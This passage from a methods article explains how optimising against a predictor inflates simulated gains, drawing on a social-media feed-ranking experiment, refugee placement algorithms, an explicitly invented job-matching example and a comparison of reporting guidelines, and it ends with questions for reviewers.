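- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones that GPT-4o, a later model, rated as ideologically surprising.
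- Diverse Approval replaced them with political posts that a smaller version of GPT-4o expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find "valuable, interesting, and engaging."
- Add News inserted posts from 95 news organisations with high reliability ratings, using a language model to match them to each user's interests.

The outcomes came from surveys and recorded behaviour, not from these ratings. The public registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), listed ten primary outcomes before the first ranking started, including polarisation, wellbeing and time spent. Stray and colleagues made a few decisions later, such as merging two outcomes about people's experiences on the platforms into one index. They also decided exactly how to combine the polarisation questions, which the registration had left open.

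Polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five rankings. The polarisation index measures how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other, and how comfortable they are having friends in each. The gap in warmth alone fell by about 1.5 points, from an average of about 40 on a 100-point scale. The table shows the effects of each ranking in standard deviations, with negative numbers meaning less polarisation, worse experiences or lower wellbeing. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

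| Ranking | Polarisation | Reported experiences | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | 0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | 0.013 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

The experience index combined questions about whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something bad for the world. The 95% interval for wellbeing is about −0.04 to 0.03, so the study rules out a large average effect but not a small positive or negative one.

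Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. A new ranking therefore does not always reduce the time users spend on a platform.

The evidence that experiences got worse is stronger than the evidence that polarisation fell. Only the first result would remain significant after a strict correction for testing ten outcomes. Picking Add News as the best ranking because of its estimate of −0.044 would also bring back the winner's curse, which is a good reason to rely on the preregistered average. However, an earlier experiment on X, which Stray and colleagues cite, supports a small effect on polarisation. It narrowed the gap in warmth by 2.1 points.

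Add News had the largest estimated fall in polarisation and the largest deterioration in experiences, so whether it improved welfare depends on how much weight each outcome deserves. The estimates also suggest that about half of the fall in polarisation came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, which not everyone would count as a benefit.

### Classifier scores and human outcomes

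A report on the classifiers' own scores would have looked quite different, because sorting posts by a score guarantees that the posts at the top score higher. If the scores are normally distributed and unrelated to the platform's original order, the first ten of 50 posts will have an average score about 1.4 standard deviations higher after reordering than before. This would be true even if the classifiers measured nothing of value.

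Stray and colleagues have not published the change in scores. They registered the average toxicity of the posts people saw as a secondary outcome, but left it for a companion study. Their supplement reports that both rankings that sorted by classifier scores moved posts by an average of about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50. A random shuffle would move posts by about a third of the list, so the feeds changed a great deal, but this does not show that they improved.

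| Measure | Uprank Bridging | Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement of posts | about 30% of the list | about 30% of the list |
| Change in classifier scores of posts seen | not published | not published |
| Change in polarisation, in standard deviations | −0.015 | −0.042 |

The two rankings moved posts equally far, but only the second had a significant effect on polarisation. The difference between their effects is too uncertain to show that moving toxic posts down caused the second ranking's effect.

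Two details of the study show how a plausible score can fail. The researchers had planned to use a classifier for nuance that did well on its test data, but they removed it after finding that it mostly measured comment length. The Diverse Approval ranking chose posts that a language model expected people in both parties to find engaging. An evaluation based on the model's ratings, which the researchers had not systematically validated, would have shown that the posts were more engaging. But users of that ranking spent half a minute less a day on X, from an average of about three minutes.

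Using held-out measures does not remove the experiment's other limits. It changed feeds only on desktop computers. Some participants dropped out, leaving 3,739 who completed the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that the rankings affected who left. The experiment also could not show how writers would respond if a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone. Stray and colleagues expect that response to reduce polarisation further, but they have not tested this.

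### Employment and social integration

For refugees, the obvious outcomes to measure besides employment include language, health, housing and friendships. Strasser Ceballos and Kern (2025), in *Location matching on shaky grounds*, tested what happens when the algorithm maximises social activity instead of employment. They applied the method of GeoMatch, the tool based on the 2018 refugee study, to a survey of refugees in Germany. They trained the models on 5,112 people who arrived from 2013 to 2015 and assigned 777 later arrivals to the 16 federal states.

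One target was finding work within three years. The other was having above-median social activity, based on questions about contact with other people, membership of organisations and leisure activities. These are the approximate rates, with predictions in the last two rows:

| Placement | Employment | High social activity |
|---|---|---|
| Actual placement (observed rates) | 15% | 28% |
| Chosen to maximise employment | 31% | 32% |
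| Chosen to maximise social activity | 20% | 44% |

Maximising employment nearly doubled the predicted employment rate but raised social activity by only 14%. Maximising social activity raised social activity by 56% and employment by 28%. Switching between these targets changed the assigned state for about 88% of the refugees.

Inflated predictions could explain much of this, apart from the choice of target. The baseline is an observed rate, as in the 2018 refugee study, and Strasser Ceballos and Kern report that the models predicted poorly. The earlier arrivals also had better outcomes, with 21% in work and 35% socially active. A model that predicted those averages for every person in every place would show gains of 38% in employment and 24% in social activity. Both figures are larger than the gains in the outcome that each assignment did not maximise, so even those gains may not be real.

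Comparing the two algorithmic assignments with each other largely removes this problem, because both rely on the same models. Targeting employment instead of social activity raises employment by about 11 points and lowers social activity by about 12 points. But the winner's curse inflates the estimate for whichever outcome was targeted, which makes the conflict between the targets look larger than it is.

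The assignments may differ for 88% of people because the best places really do depend on the target, or because the predictions are mostly noise. Two unrelated assignments would differ for about 94% of people if the states were equally large, and for somewhat fewer if they were not. To distinguish the two explanations, an analyst could train a second employment model on different refugees and count how many people it assigns to a different state than the first model did. If that number were also close to 88%, the change of target would explain little of the difference.

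The measure of social activity compares people with others surveyed in the same year, so about half would still fall below the median even if everyone became more active. Another weakness is that it comes from the same survey as the employment data. A count of local friendships or a later question about loneliness would be a useful addition.

### An inflated gain or the wrong target

In refugee matching, observed employment data can confirm or refute the claim that an algorithm's employment gain was overestimated. But no amount of employment data can settle whether employment was the right target, because that depends on how employment relates to the rest of a refugee's life. People may disagree about that even when they agree on all the facts.

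Either claim can be true without the other. The American algorithm probably raises employment, but it may still send people to places where they are lonely. The German simulation may have exaggerated the employment gain even if employment is the right goal. An agency that learns its gain was inflated should correct the figure and reconsider whether the algorithm is worth its cost. If it learns that the target was wrong, it should change what the algorithm maximises or add constraints, even if the original figure was accurate.

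Strasser Ceballos and Kern suggest that agencies consider an index that covers several aspects of integration. This would bring the target closer to welfare, but the evaluation could no longer use the outcomes in the index as held-out measures. An agency that adds social activity to the target needs a different outcome for the evaluation, such as satisfaction with the placement or whether people choose to stay once they are free to move.

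Optimising a measure closer to welfare can also reduce accuracy, because such measures often come from small surveys with noisy answers, whereas agencies already record employment for thousands of refugees. Optimising a noisy measure produces a larger winner's curse and may lead to worse placements. An agency with only a few hundred survey responses may do better to optimise employment within sensible limits and keep the survey for judging the result.

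Two German tools, Match'In and Re:Match, match refugees to towns without predicting outcomes. They compare what refugees say they need with what towns can offer, in areas such as housing, health and work. This gives refugees more influence, but some may adapt their answers to the towns available or distrust how officials will use them. Because the tools choose towns to fit stated preferences, a high match between the two is guaranteed, and evaluating the tools also requires later outcomes. Re:Match has published results on satisfaction and integration from its first pilot.

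## Writing and reading the report of a simulated result

These steps give an analyst several figures for one policy: the gain that the design predictor predicts, the gain estimated from observed outcomes, the false gain from a null simulation, and the changes in outcomes that nobody optimised. Most readers will remember only one, so a report can mislead even if every number in it is right.

### What to report, and in what order

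A full report covers seven things:

1. What the policy optimised, including the timing of the outcome and any constraints. "In work after 90 days" is better than "integration", which is much broader.
2. The predictors and cases behind the design of the policy, the choice among versions and the evaluation. If a model or a group of cases appears twice, this is the place to point it out.
3. The estimand.
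4. The gain according to the design predictor, labelled as the prediction of the model that chose the actions.
5. The gain on held-out evidence, with its interval and the number of cases that matched the policy.
6. The result of the null simulation, with its range over the runs.
7. Every held-out measure of welfare that the analyst chose in advance, including those that did not improve.

The estimand has to specify whose outcomes the estimate describes, under which policy, and compared with what. Bansak and colleagues do this well. They estimate the employment rate that one group of refugees would have had under one assignment, treating the group, the training data and the assignment as fixed. Their intervals therefore do not show how well the same method would work for next year's arrivals. The group matters even more when places are limited, because each person's placement then depends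 on who else is waiting. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* makes the same point about programmes that treat a fixed share of people, where the cutoff for treatment depends on everyone in the group.

The design predictor's gain usually needs no interval. An ordinary interval shows how much the prediction would vary with new data, but readers will take it as the range that probably contains the true gain. Of the 53 *Management Science* papers that used model-based evaluation, only nine gave an interval for the improvement, and according to Bastani and colleagues none of the nine accounted for the optimisation. Bansak and colleagues give intervals for their estimates from observed outcomes but mark the interval for the model-based figure as not available.

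An abstract has no room for all seven items. It should lead with the fifth, the gain on held-out evidence.

### An invented job-matching tool

The following example is invented. A public employment service sends each job seeker to employers in one of eight sectors. Until now it has used a random rota, so everyone had a one in eight chance of each sector. The service builds a tool that predicts each person's chance of finding work in each sector and fills the available places to maximise the total. Its full report would contain these entries:

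| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Optimised outcome | In work six months after referral, with each sector's number of places unchanged |
| Design | Boosted trees, fitted to 6,000 past job seekers |
| Choice among versions | Three versions, compared on another 1,000 |
| Evaluation | Outcomes of 1,800 later job seekers, used in no earlier step |
| Estimand | The share of those 1,800 who would have been in work under the tool's placements, minus the share who were in work under the rota |
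| Gain predicted by the model that chose the placements | 11 points (51% against an observed 40%) |
| Gain estimated by AIPW | 4 points (95% interval −2 to 10), with 225 matching cases |
| Null simulation | An average false gain of 3 points over 200 runs, with 95% of runs between 1 and 5 |
| Job satisfaction, from 0 to 10, among people in work | No change (95% interval −0.4 to 0.4) |

The 4 points come from correcting the tool's predictions. The rota happened to send 225 of the 1,800 people to the sector the tool would have chosen. The tool predicted that 51% of them would find work, but only 99 (44%) did. Subtracting this 7-point error from the 51% predicted for the whole group gives 44%, 4 points above the rota's 40%.

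That error of 7 points is about twice its standard error, so the design predictor probably overestimated the gain. If the artificial data resemble the real data, a useless tool would rarely have produced a predicted gain of 11 points. The null simulation therefore suggests that some of the gain is real, but it does not justify subtracting 3 from 11 and reporting 8. The best single estimate is 4 points, and the service cannot yet rule out that the tool does nothing.

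The result for job satisfaction also needs care, because only people with jobs could answer. If some people have jobs only because of the tool, the averages with and without it describe different groups.

### A misleading summary and an accurate one

A press officer could turn those results into this:

> The new matching tool raises employment by 11 percentage points. Tests on 1,800 new people confirmed the gain, which is far above the 3 points expected by chance. Job satisfaction was unaffected.

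An accurate summary is longer:

> The matching tool might raise the share of job seekers in work after six months by about 4 percentage points, but the evidence is compatible with anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 10. The estimate comes from the records of 1,800 past job seekers, and nobody has yet used the tool to place anyone. The model that chose the placements predicted a gain of 11 points. On artificial data where no gain was possible, the same method reported a gain of about 3 points. Job satisfaction among people who found work showed no detectable change, but a change of up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 10 remains possible.

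| Misleading wording | Accurate wording | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "raises" | "might raise" | Nobody has used the tool, and the interval includes zero. |
| "employment" | "the share of job seekers in work after six months" | The records do not show whether the jobs lasted. |
| "by 11 percentage points" | "by about 4 percentage points", with the range | The 11 comes from the model that chose the placements, and the outcomes suggest it is too high. |
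| "Tests on 1,800 new people confirmed the gain" | "The estimate comes from the records of 1,800 past job seekers" | The outcomes of those people support a gain of about 4 points, not 11. |
| "far above the 3 points expected by chance" | "the same method still reported about 3" | The 3 is a false gain on artificial data. Calling it chance invites readers to treat the remaining 8 points as real. |
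| "was unaffected" | "no detectable change" | The survey was too small to rule out a modest change. |

It is also wrong to combine the two results into a range or an average. "Between 4 and 11 points" presents the results of two methods as the ends of a range, but the actual interval runs from −2 to 10. Averaging them to 7.5 gives half the weight to a figure that the observed outcomes have cast doubt on.

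### When there is no independent evidence

Sometimes nobody can estimate the gain from observed outcomes, for example because staff followed a fixed rule. The service can still publish its figure, as long as it calls the figure a prediction:

> The model that chose these placements predicts that 51% of job seekers would find work, compared with 40% now. We have no independent evidence to test this prediction, so we don't know the size of any gain in practice. A trial that randomly assigns job seekers to the tool or the rota would measure it.

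A report should not describe a simulated gain of 11 points as "up to 11 points", because the true gain could be larger, even though model-based estimates tend to be too high. Most of Bansak and colleagues' AIPW estimates, for example, were higher than their model-based ones.

A true upper bound requires an argument that does not rely on the predictor. In the invented case, the 99 matching people who found work would also have found it under the tool, because the tool would have sent them to the same sector. If all 1,575 people whom the tool would have moved had found work too, the employment rate would have been 93%, so the gain for this group cannot exceed 53 points. This bound is valid but too loose to be useful, as is common for bounds based on so few assumptions.

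Naming the trial also makes the service consider how large it must be, and an inflated prediction can make it too small. A trial planned to detect a gain of 11 points with 80% probability needs about 320 people in each group. If the true gain is 4 points, that trial has only about an 18% chance of finding a significant effect, and the service might wrongly conclude that the tool does not work. Detecting 4 points with 80% probability takes about 2,400 people in each group. The service should therefore base the trial's size on the smallest gain that would make the tool worth its cost, not on the predicted gain.

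### When a model-based figure is good enough

Model-based evaluation is usually more precise than the alternatives, and researchers often defend it on that basis, but a precise estimate can be far from the truth. Suppose the tool's predicted gain has a standard error of 1 point across repeats of the study, while the AIPW estimate has a standard error of 3 points and no bias. The predicted gain then has a lower mean squared error than the AIPW estimate if its bias is below about 2.8 points. With a bias of 7 points, its mean squared error is much higher.

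The defence therefore holds when there is good reason to think the bias is small. It is strongest when the policy is learned from separate data and evaluated with a separate, accurate predictor. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* found in its benchmark that model-based evaluation was about as accurate as AIPW in this case. The defence does not hold merely because the unbiased estimate is noisy, as it often is with the medium-sized datasets that Bastani and colleagues warn about.

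When evaluating a claimed gain, analysts should also compare the error with the gain, because an error that is small relative to a policy's total value can be large relative to the gain. In the benchmark's data on twins, the typical error of inverse probability weighting was 1.6% of the policy's total value. But the choice of policy had little effect on that total, so the same error was 62% of the range of values that different policies could achieve.

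Another defence is that a predictor's bias cancels out when two policies are compared, but this is true only if the bias is the same for both. That is plausible when neither policy was built to maximise the predictor's estimates, but not when only one was. Suppose the service also considers a simple rule that sends people to the sector where they last worked. The predictor estimates an employment rate of 51% for the tool and 46% for the rule, but the true rates are 44% and 45%. The tool appears to be 5 points better than the rule but is actually 1 point worse.

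*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* tested how often each method picked the best policy from a list, leaving out budgets large enough to treat everyone:

| Candidates | Picking at random | Inverse probability weighting | Model-based evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three policies | 33% | 57–61% | 66–68% |
| Up to seven policies | about 15% | 31–32% | 34–36% |

*The ranges cover three ways of simulating the past decisions.*

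Model-based evaluation did slightly better in every case, but with only five datasets the advantage is uncertain. On the longer list, the policies it picked were on average slightly further from the best one. More importantly, the candidate policies came from one half of the data and the evaluation predictor from the other. The results therefore support comparing policies with a separate predictor, not with the one used to design them. The benchmark also recommends evaluating every candidate on the same set of past decisions. Otherwise a policy may rank first only because its data were easier to evaluate.

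The last defence is that early work needs some estimate. This is reasonable when the figure only guides a minor decision that is easy to reverse, such as which prototype to develop or whether to look for better data. If optimising against the design predictor yields a gain of only half a point, the team has a reason to try something else first, although a heavily restrained model may have missed a larger gain. The defence fails once the figure appears in a funding application or a decision to adopt the tool, because people who were not involved in the early work will read it as an estimate of the benefit.

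### What existing reporting guidelines require

Several groups have published reporting standards for related kinds of research. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) gives a 32-item checklist for studies that use a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. It excludes simulation, but the exclusion is mainly meant for simulations that do not fit a model to data, so a gain calculated with a fitted predictor could still fall within its scope.

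Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) wrote the *TRIPOD+AI statement* for clinical models that predict whether a patient has or will develop a condition. Its 27 main items cover how the model was developed and how accurate its predictions are. Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist is for transparent reporting and does not assess a study's quality.

ADEMP is a scheme for simulation studies of statistical methods. In *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, Morris, White and Crowther (2019) named it after the five things an author should define: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures.

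Two other sets of recommendations come close to addressing the problem of a shared predictor. *DOME* (Walsh, Fishman and colleagues, 2020) covers supervised machine learning in biology, and *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (Camacho, 2025) covers data-driven models in general.

| Guidance | Closest requirement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | Describe the methods for evaluating and selecting models, and justify that no information leaked from the test data | Whether the model behind the evaluation also chose the actions |
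| Collins and colleagues | Describe how the data served development and evaluation, and report accuracy with confidence intervals | The value of a treatment policy built on the predictions |
| Morris and colleagues | Define the estimand, and consider whether the artificial data favour one method | Gains estimated from real records |
| Walsh and colleagues | Disclose whether other models' predictions serve as inputs, and whether those models' training data are independent of the test data | Models that supply the outcomes for the evaluation |
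| Camacho | Run the complete validation procedure on artificial data with nothing to find | Which predictor produced each reported figure |

None of the five guidelines explicitly requires disclosure of a shared predictor. The invented employment service could truthfully describe its boosted trees, show that no test case entered the training data and report the model's accuracy with confidence intervals. It would then meet the central requirements for a prediction model and could still report a headline gain of 11 points. The guidelines mostly concern whether a model predicts well, and the service's model may predict well for the placements that the rota made.

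Camacho's recommendation is the most likely to expose the problem in practice, provided that the complete procedure includes the optimiser and the calculation of the gain. A journal could close the gap with one more item:

A report of a simulated result should state where the outcomes for untried actions came from. If a model supplied them, the report should state whether that model, or one of the same type or trained on the same data, also chose the actions.

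The ADEMP scheme is useful for reporting the null simulation. Morris and colleagues ask authors to report the Monte Carlo standard error, which measures the uncertainty from running a limited number of simulations. In the invented case, the false gain varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 1 point. With 200 runs, the average false gain of 3 points has a Monte Carlo standard error of 0.07 points, so more runs would hardly change that average.

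They also warn against giving a method information in the simulation that it would not have with real data. For example, if an analyst has to estimate the propensities for the real data but gives the method the exact ones in the simulation, the method will look better than it is. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* offers a template for registering a simulation study in advance. An analyst who registers the null simulation cannot try several kinds of artificial data and report only the one with the smallest false gain.

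### Questions for a reviewer

1. Where did the outcomes for untried actions come from? If a predictor supplied them, go to question 2. If the gain rests on observed outcomes, from a trial or from cases that matched the policy, go to question 3.
2. Did that predictor also choose the actions? If it did, the figure is a design prediction, and the authors should label it as one and look for observed outcomes to test it. If a separate predictor supplied the outcomes, it may still share the first one's systematic errors, especially if it is of the same type. Ask how large its errors are for the actions that the policy chooses.
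3. Did any outcome in the evaluation help to build, tune or select the policy? If so, the authors need to relearn the policy without those outcomes or test it on new cases. Refitting only the predictor may make the overestimate worse.
4. Does the interval for the held-out gain include zero? If it does, the authors have not shown that the policy helps. If it also includes gains large enough to matter, they have not shown that the policy is useless either, and a larger study may be worthwhile.
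5. How large a gain does the whole method report when none is possible? A false gain close to the claimed one means that the claim is weak evidence. A much smaller one is reassuring, but the authors should not subtract it. If they have not run the simulation, ask them to.
6. Which outcomes did nobody optimise, and do all of those chosen in advance appear in the results? If there are none, the paper supports a claim about the proxy but not about welfare. If some are missing, ask for them before accepting any claim that people are better off.
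7. Which figure is in the title or abstract? If it is the design predictor's, ask the authors to replace it with the held-out estimate and its interval, or to call it a prediction if they have no held-out estimate.
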